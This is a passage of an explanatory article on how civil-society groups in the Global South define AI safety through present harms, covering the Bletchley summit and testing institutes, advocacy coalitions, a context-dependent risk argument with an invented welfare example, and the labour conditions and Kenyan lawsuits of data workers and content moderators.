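# How civil society in Africa, Latin America and South Asia defines AI safety by present harms

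## The coalitions and the two meanings of AI safety

AI safety is research and policy that aims to keep artificial intelligence from doing serious harm, but people disagree about which harms it covers. Since 2023, governments have mostly used the term for dangers from the most capable models, such as help with building weapons or a loss of human control. Many civil-society organisations in Africa, Latin America and South Asia want it to also cover present harms, meaning harms to people that AI systems or their production already cause. Civil society means organisations outside government and business, such as rights groups, unions, research institutes and community networks.

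These organisations work mainly on four present harms. Companies give poor pay and little protection to data workers, the people who label, rate, write or filter material for AI systems. Developers release models they have hardly tested in low-resource languages, which have little digital text or speech for training or testing. Police forces and ministries buy surveillance systems from abroad. Welfare offices and lenders use software to make decisions that the people affected cannot challenge. The organisations usually speak of the "Global South", a loose name for Africa, Latin America and the Caribbean, and most of Asia, whose countries share a broadly similar economic and political position. Some authors prefer "Global Majority".

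### What governments meant after Bletchley

Britain hosted 27 other countries and the European Union at Bletchley Park in November 2023 for the first AI Safety Summit. The governments said in *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) that particular safety risks arise at the "frontier" of AI, meaning from what the most capable general-purpose models of the time can do. They worried that people would deliberately misuse these models or lose control of them, especially in cybersecurity and biotechnology, and warned of possible catastrophic harm.

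The Bletchley Declaration has a passage on AI in housing, employment, health and justice, and its signatories called fairness, privacy and human rights critically important. But they left those matters largely to existing forums, and the work programme at the end of the text concerns frontier risk. Brazil, Chile, India, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda all took part in the summit on these terms.

None of the six appears among the participants in a smaller session on testing, held on the second day. According to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), ten countries and the EU met ten companies there, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and agreed to work together on testing the next generation of models before and after release. As its contribution, Britain launched its AI Safety Institute, a public body that tests AI models and studies their risks. Other governments later set up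 their own.

In a typical test, a developer gives the institute access to a model that the public cannot yet use, and government evaluators look for dangerous abilities. *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, a May 2026 announcement from the US standards agency NIST, says that developers often reduce or remove a model's safeguards first so that evaluators can see what it can do without them. By then, the American testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), had completed more than 40 evaluations. These tests measure model risk, which comes from what a model can do. They give much less information about deployment risk, which arises when a system is used among particular institutions, languages and people.

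The arrangement depends on the companies' consent, because the British institute has no legal power to demand a model (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, 2026). In September 2026 the White House asked American developers to withhold new models from the institute until US agencies had finished reviewing them, and the institute went without early access for 17 days. The administration changed course in October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The US framework for testing models' hacking abilities is also voluntary, as Stanciuc reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (2026). If Britain can lose access, a country with no institute and no frontier developer has very little to bargain with.

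The word "safety" has become less common in official names. Britain renamed its body the AI Security Institute in 2025. In December of that year, the international network of institutes became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. Kenya is the only one of its ten members from Africa, Latin America or South Asia. Still, the members have moved some way towards their critics. In the AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, they agree that evaluators should consider different languages and cultures, because safeguards may work differently from place to place. They list how to test a whole system, rather than just the model inside it, as an open question.

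### The wider meaning, and the Brookings series

Critics in the South object first to the assumption that everyone agrees on what safety means. At the opening of a United Nations meeting in July 2026, Secretary-General António Guterres argued that AI stays safe as it moves between countries once they align their testing and their rules on responsibility. Orembo (2026) replied in *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms* that this assumes an agreement on safety that countries have not reached. Tattle, an Indian organisation that builds safeguards for AI systems, had already made a similar complaint based on its practical experience. Its staff wrote in *What is AI Safety* (2025) that most of the literature comes from the Global North, concerns English-language models and their English-speaking users, and treats trust and safety as universal concepts.

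The wider meaning can include frontier risk. Research ICT Africa's *African perspectives are missing from AI safety* (2025) reproduces a definition from the Global Center on AI Governance, a research hub in Cape Town, that covers security, ethical, socioeconomic, environmental, technical and existential risks. Existential risks are threats to humanity's survival, so this definition includes the Bletchley concerns. Like the official usage, however, it applies only to "highly advanced" AI systems, which excludes much of the software behind present harms, such as welfare-scoring programs.

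In February 2025, the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, published an early attempt to collect regional definitions of AI safety. The computer scientist Chinasa T. Okolo edited the series of commentaries, in which six contributors covered Africa, Southeast Asia, Oceania, the Caribbean and Latin America. Okolo (2025), in *A new writing series*, defined AI safety as the research, strategies and policies meant to make systems reliable, in line with human values and free of serious harm. She included both immediate and long-term risks, but argued that the dominant discussion favours abstract future scenarios over harms that marginalised communities suffer now. She extended this argument to benchmarks, the fixed sets of questions developers use to score and compare models. Several popular benchmarks lean on American law, history and culture, and she proposed adding tests such as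 the West African school-leaving examination.

Five of the contributors defined AI safety very differently in a webinar, Brookings' *Globalizing Perspectives on AI Safety* (2025). Ben Kereopa-Yorke, a Māori researcher who wrote on Oceania, said that the AI safety movement had failed and that safety means "controlling present damage", including the water and power that data centres consume. Craig Ramlal of the University of the West Indies wanted a broad term covering cultural misrepresentation, dependence on foreign systems and control over local data. Grace Chege of the ILINA Program, which trains African safety researchers, stayed close to the official usage, defining AI safety as work to prevent societal harm from frontier systems, including current risks that could grow with them. Jam Kraprayoon spoke about frontier models as a tool for cybercrime, a pressing matter in Southeast Asia,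 where scam centres in Myanmar and Cambodia already employ vast numbers of people.

Maia Levy Daniel reported that Latin America has no clear definition of AI safety and that Spanish has no perfect translation of the term. She said that bills in the region include provisions for impact assessments and transparency but, apart from Brazil's, give little detail on what companies must do.

The Brookings series cannot establish what any region thinks, because Brookings chose the speakers, they gave personal views, and none covered South Asia. However, Chege and Kraprayoon both used the frontier-centred meaning, which makes it hard to call that meaning simply Northern. The opposing view is not unique to the South either. *Beyond AI Safety Narratives*, written by human-rights advocates for the American legal forum Just Security, describes "AI safety" as a distraction from AI's unequal effects on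 already marginalised groups.

### The organisations

Research institutes supply much of the evidence and vocabulary. Research ICT Africa studies digital policy across the continent, and Orembo leads its international work. The Global Center on AI Governance compiles the Global Index on Responsible AI, which compares countries' policies and practice. It has also started an African hub on AI safety, peace and security. Digital Futures Lab, in India, studies how technology changes societies in the Global South. The Institute for Technology and Society in Rio de Janeiro (ITS Rio) works on Brazilian technology law and policy.

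Rights groups turn such research into legal and political demands. The Collaboration on International ICT Policy for East and Southern Africa (CIPESA) comments on national AI strategies and has analysed AI governance in 14 African countries. Derechos Digitales, which began in Chile, defends digital rights across Latin America. Data Privacy Brasil does research and advocacy on data protection, and IT for Change, an Indian organisation, approaches digital policy through development and economic justice.

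Masakhane is a network of researchers, many of them volunteers, who build datasets and language tools for African languages, so its members both criticise AI systems and make them. Worker organisations such as Kenya's Data Labelers Association and the African Content Moderators Union press for better pay, secure contracts and mental-health care. Their members label data and moderate content themselves, so these organisations have the most direct experience of the harms they describe.

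### The two coalitions

Much of this advocacy reaches the United Nations through two coalitions. *The Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance* (2026), by CADE, a project that follows civil society in digital policy, reports that the Forum has 45 organisations and the Alliance has 26.

The Global South Alliance is a network of digital-rights organisations. Aapti Institute in India, Data Privacy Brasil, and Paradigm Initiative, which works across Africa, founded it in 2022 and still steer it. CIPESA, Derechos Digitales and Research ICT Africa were early members. The Alliance doubled in size in 2025, adding groups from countries including Nepal, Burundi, Egypt and Paraguay. According to Data Privacy Brasil's *The Global South Alliance welcomes 13 new members*, members must be non-profits, think tanks or collectives that are based in the Global South or led by people from there,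 and they must be able to attend monthly online meetings.

The Global Digital Justice Forum draws on a broader range of movements. According to IT for Change's *Global Digital Justice Forum*, it brings together digital-rights networks, development organisations, feminist groups, corporate watchdogs, trade unions and cooperatives, and IT for Change runs its secretariat. CADE quotes the Forum describing its members as Global South organisations, but the Association for Progressive Communications, itself a member, also counts allies in the Global North as part of the coalition.

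The Alliance and the Forum emphasize different things. In its submission to the UN, as reported in CADE's *Global South Alliance calls for rights-based and inclusive UN AI governance process*, the Alliance asked governments to define red lines, meaning uses of AI to ban outright. The Global Digital Justice Forum began from economics. In its *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), it asked for "common but differentiated responsibilities", a principle from climate law that all states share a duty, but those with more power and more blame carry more of it. The Forum has also rejected the model of internet governance in which companies have equal standing with governments. Many digital-rights campaigners elsewhere disagree, because they value that model as a check on states.

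The two coalitions still agreed on a joint statement in July 2026, which CIPESA published in full in *Joint Statement* (2026). Its demands range from a moratorium on high-risk systems (a suspension of their sale and use) to publicly owned computing power. Much of it addresses the AI value chain, which covers all the steps behind an AI system, from minerals and data work to sale and use. The statement discusses rights, extraction and corporate impunity but never uses the word "safety", so anyone who reads it as a position on AI safety has already accepted the wider meaning of the term.

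### Delhi, Geneva and the limits of "Global South"

Two meetings in 2026 gave these arguments an audience. The India AI Impact Summit, held in New Delhi in February, was the fourth in the series that began at Bletchley and the first in the Global South. It produced a non-binding declaration and voluntary company commitments, as Nolan reported in *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026). The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, is the first forum under a General Assembly mandate where all member states discuss the subject with companies, researchers and civil society. According to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*, 163 countries sent delegations.

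Governments and most other groups set different priorities in the more than 1,500 written submissions made before Geneva. The ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, reported in *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026) that governments were the only group to put capacity-building first. Most other groups put safety first. The ITU counted governments of all regions together, but the South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, took a similar position. Its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) calls AI "first and foremost a development issue" for the Global South. A ministry that wants more AI quickly and a rights group that wants a moratorium on some of it can both claim to speak for the South.

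The countries have little in common when it comes to AI. India opened a safety institute in January 2025, and its electronics minister expects over $200 billion of investment in AI and related technology within two years. But Okolo found that no Caribbean country outside Latin America had published a national AI strategy by early 2025. China fits the group least well. It often presents itself as a developing country, but the two coalitions name Chinese corporations alongside American ones as the powers that dominate global AI.

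## The argument that safety depends on where a system is used

Campaigners and researchers from many countries in Africa, Latin America and South Asia argue that nobody can tell whether an AI system is safe by examining the system alone. Orembo set out a short version of this argument three weeks after the Geneva meeting. She called risk "relational", meaning that it arises between a system, the institution that uses it and the people affected.

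1. The harm that an AI system does depends on all three of these, and not only on its code.
2. Safety institutes mostly test for model risk.
3. Other safety instruments, such as risk tiers, transparency reports and voluntary commitments, work only where courts, regulators, reliable records and the press can act on what they reveal.
4. Many countries that import AI systems have less of this background.
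5. A model can therefore pass every frontier test and still harm people elsewhere, although nobody has changed the model.

The argument depends mostly on its third step. Suppose a lender publishes figures showing that its credit-scoring software rejects most street traders. In one country, a newspaper reports the figures, the regulator investigates and a court orders the lender to change its practice. In another, nobody has the power or the money to follow up, so publishing the figures leads to no action. Orembo also counts reliable electricity and formal jobs among the background conditions, the latter because they produce records that informal workers lack.

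The conclusion is easy to accept because frontier tests do not check for wrongly refused loans. The fourth step is a generalisation that Orembo supports with examples but no measurements. She also acknowledges that Northern institutions are imperfect.

### An invented example

In an example with invented figures, two countries buy the same software to decide who qualifies for a food allowance. Each programme covers 2 million households, and the software wrongly cuts off 1% of them, or 20,000. In the first country, households receive a letter with the reason, and a local official can reverse the decision. Appeals restore the allowance to 80% of the households wrongly cut off, so 4,000 stay excluded. In the second, the letter gives no reason and the appeals office is a day's journey away. Appeals restore the allowance to only 5%, so 19,000 stay excluded.

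Both countries use the same model. The number of lasting exclusions is the number of households multiplied by the error rate and by the share of errors that nobody corrects. A model test can measure only the error rate. For the second country to reach 4,000 exclusions without improving its appeals, the developer would have to cut the error rate from 1% to about 0.2%. The first country could use a model with a 4% error rate and still have 16,000 exclusions, fewer than the second has now.

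In practice, the error rate would probably differ between the countries too, because one would have better records than the other. A good appeals process also cannot fully make up for an inaccurate model, because a family that wins its appeal after six months has still gone without the allowance for that time.

### What governments said in Geneva

Three governments made parts of this argument on 7 July, in the UN Dialogue's session on safety. In the United Nations' *Thematic discussion 3*, an automatic transcript of the session, Pakistan's delegate said that safety is "contextual", shaped by language, culture and local realities, but that a small number of states and firms set the standards. The delegate said that "a nation cannot trust what it cannot assess", and wanted the ability to evaluate AI systems to count as part of safety.

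Costa Rica's science minister, who co-chaired the session, said the imbalance lasts because the countries and companies with the most computing power also have the most influence over which risks evaluators measure, and in which languages. In 2025, American institutions produced 59 notable AI models, Chinese institutions 35 and the rest of the world 13.

According to Orembo, South Africa's delegate demanded frameworks that reflect the realities of developing countries. The delegate credited existing frameworks, including the European Union's AI Act, with helping to establish a shared baseline on safety, and warned that countries pursuing digital sovereignty could end up with incompatible rules.

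None of the three wanted countries to work separately. Costa Rica's minister argued that even if safety depends on context, test results from one country can be useful in another. She warned against using national context as an excuse for systems that cannot compare evidence, and proposed that countries agree on comparable risk classifications and multilingual testing methods before the next Dialogue in 2027. An Australian member of the UN's scientific panel described how safety institutes in the international network have already worked this way on a small scale, using a common method to test language models while each country concentrated on different languages.

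Governments also have reasons to like the argument. Pakistan asked for states to make safety norms at the UN, where they participate as equals. That would give Pakistan's government more say, but not necessarily the people its systems affect. A ministry can cite local context against critics at home as easily as against a foreign company.

### The decolonial roots

Researchers had set out much of this argument before governments began to hold AI safety summits. In *Algorithmic Colonization of Africa* (2020), the cognitive scientist Abeba Birhane argued that Western technology companies were repeating patterns of colonial rule for profit, using their control of digital infrastructure where colonial governments had used force. She stressed that she was rejecting a business model and not AI itself, and praised a Kenyan team's software for detecting disease in cassava plants.

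Her clearest example of why context matters is mammography, not an AI system. Mammograms have helped to detect breast cancer early in rich countries. The scanners work the same way in sub-Saharan Africa, but they save fewer lives there because patients tend to be younger, many arrive with advanced disease and treatment is scarce. Physical examinations therefore serve these women better.

Birhane added that importing software holds back local products. She wrote that Nigeria imports 90% of the software it uses and that local firms mostly build extensions to foreign packages. This is weaker evidence than the medical example because the 90% figure comes from an advocacy group's web page and cannot show whether imports displaced local software or met a need that local products did not.

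*Decolonial AI* (Mohamed, Png and Isaac, 2020) draws on decolonial theory, which studies how colonial power relations outlast colonial rule. It sorts the problems with AI into three groups: oppression by automated decisions, exploitation of workers and test populations, and dispossession, where rules concentrate power and assets in a few hands. Mohamed and Isaac worked at DeepMind, so this criticism came partly from inside the industry.

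In their account of exploitation, harm might gather where protections are weak because some companies deliberately test unfinished products there, a practice known as "ethics dumping". Their main example is Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy that worked on elections in Nigeria in 2015 and Kenya in 2017. They write that it chose these countries partly for their weaker data-protection laws, and meant to use the tools later in Britain and the United States. The Nigerian case fits this better than the Kenyan one, since the company had already worked on the 2016 American election before the Kenyan election. If they are right about the motive, weak institutions attract harmful systems as well as failing to stop them.

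Mohamed and colleagues also criticised the Asilomar principles, a set of AI guidelines from 2017, for failing to separate social safety from technical safety. This distinction resembles Orembo's between deployment risk and model risk. Several of their cases, however, come from rich countries. American hospitals used an algorithm that treated past health spending as a sign of medical need, and it turned away Black patients more often than white ones. The data company Palantir tested predictive policing in New Orleans without public approval. So these harms occur where people are weakly protected and lack political power, which only roughly matches the divide between North and South. The three researchers warned against such simple divisions.

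In *At the Tensions of South and North*, Png (2022) compared Northern and Southern governance agendas. She found that Northern institutions discussed risks ranging from runaway AI and autonomous weapons to bias and a lack of transparency. Southern writers added the ownership of cables and data centres, patents, mining, data work and the testing of unfinished products on vulnerable populations. They also worried about systems that do not fit their surroundings, such as traffic software trained on North American roads and used in Central America.

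Png's main addition is the question of who gets to decide. She describes a "paradox of participation", in which an institution can invite more people from the South while others keep control of the agenda and the money, so the harms continue. She proposes three roles for Southern governments and organisations: challenging arrangements that exclude them, having recognised authority to say what counts as harm, and offering other ways of governing, such as alliances between Southern countries.

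Even people who are invited may be unable to attend. Geetha Raju, of the Centre for Responsible AI in India, could not get a visa in time for the Geneva session, so a colleague had to speak for her. The subject was how to report harm from AI so that no community is left out.

Png also saw that governments and their citizens often want different things. Kenya planned a national biometric identity system, and Birhane warned that it could shut out minorities who had long struggled to obtain the documents needed to enrol. The Nubian Rights Forum and the Kenya Human Rights Commission, whose people knew the local context best, sued the government, arguing that the system violated privacy and equality.

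### The engineering roots

One can reach the same conclusion without any theory of colonialism. In her essay for Tattle, Aditi Aggarwal links AI safety to safety engineering, the field that tries to prevent accidents in chemical factories, cars and nuclear plants. She argues that AI developers have concentrated on aligning models with human values and keeping them under control, and have assumed that users share the developers' values. She wants lists of risks that start from the places where people will use a system. She also asks whether developers can adapt a model built in the North at all for places that nobody had in mind when designing it.

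Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, applied the engineers' approach to AI more fully. He was replying to the first International AI Safety Report, a review by 96 experts that defined an AI system's safety mainly as avoiding harmful outputs. Dobbe explained that engineers who study accidents involving software treat safety as a property of a whole system, including its operators, procedures and surrounding organisation. Safety in this sense differs from reliability, which can be measured in a single part.

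The reliability of a system's parts does not determine whether the system is safe. Accurate facial recognition can help people with bad intentions marginalise a group more efficiently. Aviation uses AI weather forecasts that are sometimes wrong, but this is usually acceptable because live measurements correct them and pilots train for sudden changes. In the invented example, the appeals office in the first country has the same role as those pilots.

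Dobbe works in the Netherlands, and two American computer scientists made a similar point a year earlier. In *AI safety is not a model property*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) compared building a model that nobody can misuse to building a computer that nobody can use for bad things. Someone who finds Birhane's comparison with colonialism exaggerated can therefore still accept that safety depends on where a system is used.

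### Why model tests still matter

Testing models is still worthwhile. In *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, Cullen (2024) replied to Narayanan and Kapoor that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or the setting around it. He argued for choosing the right place for each measure, and saw no use in blanket statements that exclude one or the other.

The invented example supports his argument. In the first country, preventing 100 errors saves 20 households from lasting exclusion, because appeals would have corrected the other 80 errors. In the second country, it saves 95. A more accurate model therefore prevents nearly five times as much lasting exclusion where appeals barely work, so people with weak institutions have the most to gain from good model tests, provided that the tests measure the errors that affect them.

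Good institutions in the country of use offer little protection against some dangers. If a model helps someone make a biological weapon, an appeals office will not stop the disease from crossing the border. The International AI Safety Report's lead writer told the Geneva session that laboratory studies and real incidents now support such concerns, and that governments cannot dismiss them as speculation. Orembo calls these concerns legitimate and asks for deployment risks to receive attention as well.

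Her two kinds of risk also overlap more than they seem to. She classes language failures as deployment risks, but a laboratory could find the defect in a model that mistranslates medical advice if it tested the language. Conversely, hacking is a standard model risk, but the damage depends heavily on how well the hospitals and banks under attack can defend themselves. The distinction is more useful as a checklist than as a way to classify harms. At the Geneva session, a member of the UN's scientific panel made a similar recommendation when she asked evaluators to look beyond models to the tools, surroundings and users that come with them.

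### How far the word "safety" stretches

If safety depends on courts, offices and records, the term may seem to cover every injustice that involves a computer. It would then be too broad to guide anyone's work. A safety institute cannot inspect every welfare office, and it would have no way to decide what to do first.

A reasonable reply is to count a harm as an AI safety problem only if the system contributes to it and a change to the system, or to the way an institution uses it, would prevent or reduce it. All 20,000 wrongful exclusions in the invented example meet this test. If a parliament halves the food allowance and a computer calculates the new payments, the resulting hunger does not meet it, because the cut would cause the same hunger if clerks calculated the payments by hand.

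This limit fits the engineering tradition, in which safety means finding hazards and controlling them through design and management. Dobbe says the same methods can also serve fairness, justice and privacy, but he treats these as additional public values, distinct from safety. Some of the concerns that Png collected would then not count as safety concerns. Patent rules and the ownership of undersea cables affect who profits from AI and who can afford to test it, and they may be unjust, but they are mainly questions of trade and development.

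Accurate facial recognition used by a repressive police force is a harder case. The software works as intended, and the police are to blame for the persecution. The harm still counts under this test, because without the software the police could not pick so many people out of a crowd. Banning that use, or refusing to sell the system to that police force, would reduce the harm.

### Slow harm and the word "existential"

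Orembo goes further and calls deployment risks "existential" because of their "slow violence", meaning damage that builds up gradually and attracts little notice. She uses "existential" to describe threats to the lives and livelihoods of particular people, whereas it usually describes threats to humanity's survival.

She has a point about attention. People notice a sudden disaster more readily than the same number of deaths spread over ten years and a thousand villages, and a family that loses its food allowance goes hungry whether or not the loss makes the news. But the two meanings differ in ways that matter for policy. The second country in the invented example could open more appeals offices next year and restore most of the 19,000 households. Nobody could reverse human extinction, which is the main reason some researchers give it so much weight even if it is unlikely. Using one word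 for both hides that difference, and may lead readers to reject her whole argument because they reject the comparison.

The argument holds without the word. "Life-threatening" would accurately describe the worst of her cases and distinguish them from the others. A wrong medical translation or a lost welfare payment can kill someone, while a refused loan usually does not, though it may keep a trader poor for years.

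## Data workers and the labour behind AI systems

The food-allowance software in the invented example harmed people only once an office began to use it, but data workers can be harmed earlier, while a company is still building its system. Tests of the finished model will not reveal this harm. For example, a chatbot may refuse to write a rape scene partly because someone in Nairobi read hundreds of such scenes and marked each one as forbidden.

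### From the AI company to the trained model

Companies need labelled examples to train AI systems. A self-driving car needs street images in which somebody has outlined the pedestrians, and a safety filter needs texts that somebody has sorted into acceptable and unacceptable. The company writes instructions and hires either an outsourcing firm, which employs people in an office, or an online platform, which offers small tasks to anyone with an account. Workers label the material, reviewers check some of it, and the company receives a dataset. Engineers then train a model on the dataset until it predicts the label a person would choose for new material. By this stage, nobody can tell from the data who labelled it or under what conditions.

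Much of what clients pay for data work never reaches the workers. The best-known figures come from Kenya, where Billy Perrigo reported for TIME in January 2023 that OpenAI had agreed to pay Sama, an outsourcing firm founded in San Francisco, $12.50 an hour for labelling descriptions of sexual abuse, violence and hate speech. The workers took home between about $1.32 and $2 an hour, or 11% to 16% of that rate. Sama replied that the rate also had to cover offices, benefits, supervisors and quality checks. Platform workers are usually paid per task instead of earning a wage, and the platform can change the price from one day to the next.

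Legal responsibility tends to fall only on the outsourcing firm. The worker's contract is with that firm, so if she sues the AI company, it can reply that it never employed her, even if it chose her software and set her targets. This defence is stronger when the company and the worker are in different countries. In IHRB's *Content moderation is a new factory floor of exploitation*, a researcher from the labour-rights group Equidem argues that clients benefit from weak enforcement in the countries where their contractors operate.

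Workers and clients both lack important information. Workers may not know what they will see until it appears on the screen, and confidentiality agreements then stop them from talking about it. *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims* (Muthoni, 2026) describes a suit in which former Sama workers presented an exit form that bound them to silence about the firm and their work for five years. Managers, however, collect a great deal of data about the workers. People consulted for *Engineered precarities* (2026), a paper from the German development agency GIZ, described live video checks, little tolerance for mistakes and pressure to meet volume and accuracy targets. A client can learn from such data how fast a team works, but hardly ever that the instructions make no sense in the team's language or that half the team cannot sleep.

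### Why somebody has to look

To build a good filter, engineers need people to read and label many examples of acceptable and unacceptable text. A list of banned words is not enough, because a threat, a court judgment and a survivor's testimony may all use the same words. People must also label a second set of examples that the model has never seen, so that engineers can measure how often the filter misses child abuse or blocks a news report about it. When new slang appears or the rules change, people have to label examples again. Social media moderators do a slightly different job, deciding whether a particular post stays up, but companies can also use their decisions to train filters.

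Language models can now do much of the first sorting, and developers often use one model to label data for another, so people see less material. People still have to check the labels, however, and the cases left for them are likely to be new and ambiguous. An hour of the remaining work may therefore be no easier than before.

Employers can reduce the damage by blurring images, muting the sound, limiting hours and paying for counselling. Scale AI, the American data company that owns the platform Remotasks, told AFP (2025) that it warns workers about disturbing topics, lets them stop a task at any time and runs an anonymous support line.

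Sama ended its contract with OpenAI in February 2022, eight months early, and stopped content moderation altogether the following year. In July 2023, four people who had worked on the project asked Kenya's parliament to investigate. Hellerstein (2023) reported in *In Nairobi’s Silicon Savanna, African workers are taking on Big Tech* that by that autumn, moderators who had worked on Facebook, TikTok and ChatGPT were jointly making demands of the technology companies.

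After Sama gave up content moderation, it kept labelling data for Meta, including footage from Meta's smart glasses. In February 2026, Sama workers told Swedish and Kenyan journalists that they were watching people's private and sexual moments. Sama was again showing its staff distressing material, this time as "data annotation". Meta ended the contract less than two months later, which Sama says affected 1,108 workers, according to Ars Technica's *Meta cuts contractors who reported seeing Ray-Ban Meta users have sex* (2026). The timing does not prove that Meta was retaliating.

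### What workers report

The most detailed account from Latin America is Posada's *Data Work and Platform Extractivism* (2026). He interviewed 38 data workers, most of them Venezuelan, and analysed web traffic and the instructions that workers received. One family of four returned to Venezuela after losing its income in Colombia during the pandemic. The 13-year-old son opened an account on the platform Hive and labelled street scenes on an old school computer until he had earned 18 cents. His father made just over $2 on his first day. By December 2020 the whole family was working, and they earned $20 in one day. Then the rates fell, and by the following summer they could no longer earn the $5 a week that Hive required before paying them.

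The family told Posada that they were grateful for the money. Nobody in this account forced them to work, and no single person treated them cruelly, but the platform changed its prices. They had no contract, no manager to complain to and no better job to go to. Posada's research shows how the platforms could find educated people, and their children, who would work for so little. The sample is small and comes from a country in economic collapse, so it cannot show what data workers earn on average.

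Equidem's *Scroll. Click. Suffer* (2025) draws on interviews with 113 content moderators and data labellers in Colombia, Ghana, Kenya and the Philippines, some of whom worked on material for Meta, TikTok and ChatGPT. The workers described post-traumatic stress, dependence on drugs or alcohol, sexual harm, action against unions and punishment for speaking out. Brookings' *Reimagining the future of data and AI labor in the Global South* reports that Equidem found 60 incidents of psychological harm among 76 workers in Colombia, Ghana and Kenya. These figures may come from the same research, without the Philippine interviews. They don't give a rate of illness, because one person can report several incidents and people who agree to such an interview may have had worse experiences than their colleagues.

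Two of the companies disputed the findings. According to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre (2025), Meta said it requires its contractors to provide trained support on site around the clock, and OpenAI said it had investigated the claims and found no evidence for them. Outsiders cannot easily judge between these accounts, partly because of the confidentiality agreements.

The Fairwork project at Oxford surveyed more than 700 platform workers, and Brookings reports that none of the 15 platforms the project assessed scored above the "bare minimum" on pay, conditions, contracts, management and representation.

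In the Data Workers' Inquiry, which began publishing in 2024, data workers in several countries investigate their own workplaces, with pay and support from academics in Germany and at the DAIR Institute, an independent AI research group. One of these workers, the Ethiopian journalist Fasica Berhane Gebrekidan, had moderated posts about the war in Tigray from Nairobi. She interviewed her former colleagues about the work and the drugs some of them took to get through it. Researchers working this way do not use random samples or claim to be neutral, but they have better access because people tell a former colleague things that they would not tell a visiting academic.

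### The Kenyan lawsuits

Sama's Nairobi office once handled most of Facebook's content moderation for Africa. In 2019, Sama dismissed Daniel Motaung, a South African who worked there, after he organised more than 100 colleagues. Motaung sued Sama and Meta in May 2022, as TIME reported in *Meta Accused of Human Trafficking and Union Busting in Kenya*. He argues that misleading job advertisements, which gave no warning of what the job involved, amounted to forced labour, and that bringing people from other African countries on false pretences was trafficking. Sama called the allegations "both inaccurate and disappointing", according to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre.

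In January 2023 Meta and Sama decided to close the moderation centre. That March, 183 moderators sued over their dismissal, and later reports put the number at 185 or 187. The moderators said that Meta had told its next contractor, Majorel, not to hire anyone from Sama. According to Muthoni, they also claimed that moderators in Kenya earned about $2.20 an hour while those in Europe and the United States earned $18 to $20. Differences in the cost of living, which these figures do not account for, are unlikely to explain a gap of eight or nine times. Meta, Sama and Majorel deny the claims and say that professionals were there to look after the moderators' mental health.

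For years the courts dealt mainly with whether anyone could sue Meta in Kenya. Meta argued that it was an American and Irish company, did no business in the country and had never employed the moderators. Toussaint Nothias, a scholar at New York University, has traced the rulings that followed. In February 2023 Justice Jacob Gakeri refused to remove Meta from Motaung's case, after hearing that the company offered its products and earned advertising revenue in Kenya. In June Justice Byram Ongaya went further in the second case. According to Mwananchi's *Inside the intriguing fight for Meta content moderation jobs*, he ruled that Meta "owned the job" and that Sama was merely its agent. One reason was that the moderators worked in Facebook's own software. He also issued interim orders requiring Sama to keep paying them and Facebook to provide psychiatric care.

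Mediation failed later that year, and in December the court declined to hold Meta in contempt. Meta lost its appeal on jurisdiction in September 2024. The ruling matters beyond Facebook because any AI company that buys labelling through a contractor could raise the same defence. But it settled only where the moderators may sue and left open whether Meta had wronged them.

The moderators filed their medical evidence that December. Dr Ian Kanyanya, head of mental health services at Kenyatta National Hospital, had diagnosed more than 140 of them with post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) and other conditions, according to CNN's *Facebook inflicted ‘lifelong trauma’ on Kenyan content moderators, campaigners say* (2024). News Central's *Former Facebook Moderators in Kenya Sue Over Mental Health* quotes his opinion that many were still in a "precarious emotional state" about a year after they stopped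 moderating.

A senior clinician's examination is much better evidence than a questionnaire, but on its own it cannot show how much of the illness came from the work. The claimants' lawyers submitted the reports, there was no comparison group, and nobody had examined the moderators before they started. Some had also lived through the conflicts they were moderating. One man told Hellerstein that he saw his friends' faces in the material within weeks of joining Sama. A court may not need to separate these causes completely, because an employer who gives war footage to people who know the victims can expect it to harm them.

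The case has moved slowly since. Capital FM's *Delay in Meta Moderators Case Sparks Outcry from Petitioners* (2026) reported that a judge had postponed rulings due in February 2026. In April the court ordered Laura O'Hanlon, a Meta director, to face cross-examination about her sworn statement. The moderators say she wrongly denied in it that Meta had any part in hiring and dismissing them. Capital Business' *FB-owner faces Court setback as Kenyan Judge summons executives* (2026) reports that the ruling covered both petitions, which the court had joined, and that the parties were still waiting for a hearing date. Almost four years after Motaung sued, the court had not heard the main claims. According to Ngugi's *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators Who Say the Job Damaged* (2026), The Oversight Lab, the organisation run by the moderators' lawyer, Mercy Mutemi, was still calling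 for compensation in November.

Two other Kenyan suits are easy to confuse with these. In August 2026, 30 people who had labelled data for Meta at Sama, some of it from the smart glasses, asked a court to cancel their confidentiality agreements and award them Sh3.6 billion. They also put the claim at Sh100 million each, which totals only Sh3 billion. In the other suit, which concerns Facebook's users, two Ethiopians and the Katiba Institute, a Kenyan rights group, accuse Meta of amplifying hatred during the war in Tigray. Gathimba (2026) explains in *Meta Returns to Kenya’s High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia* that the High Court accepted this case because Facebook had a review centre in Nairobi when they filed it. Sama stopped that work three months later. If a court's jurisdiction depends on a local office, a company that expects to be sued has a reason to close the office first.

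### The government's reply

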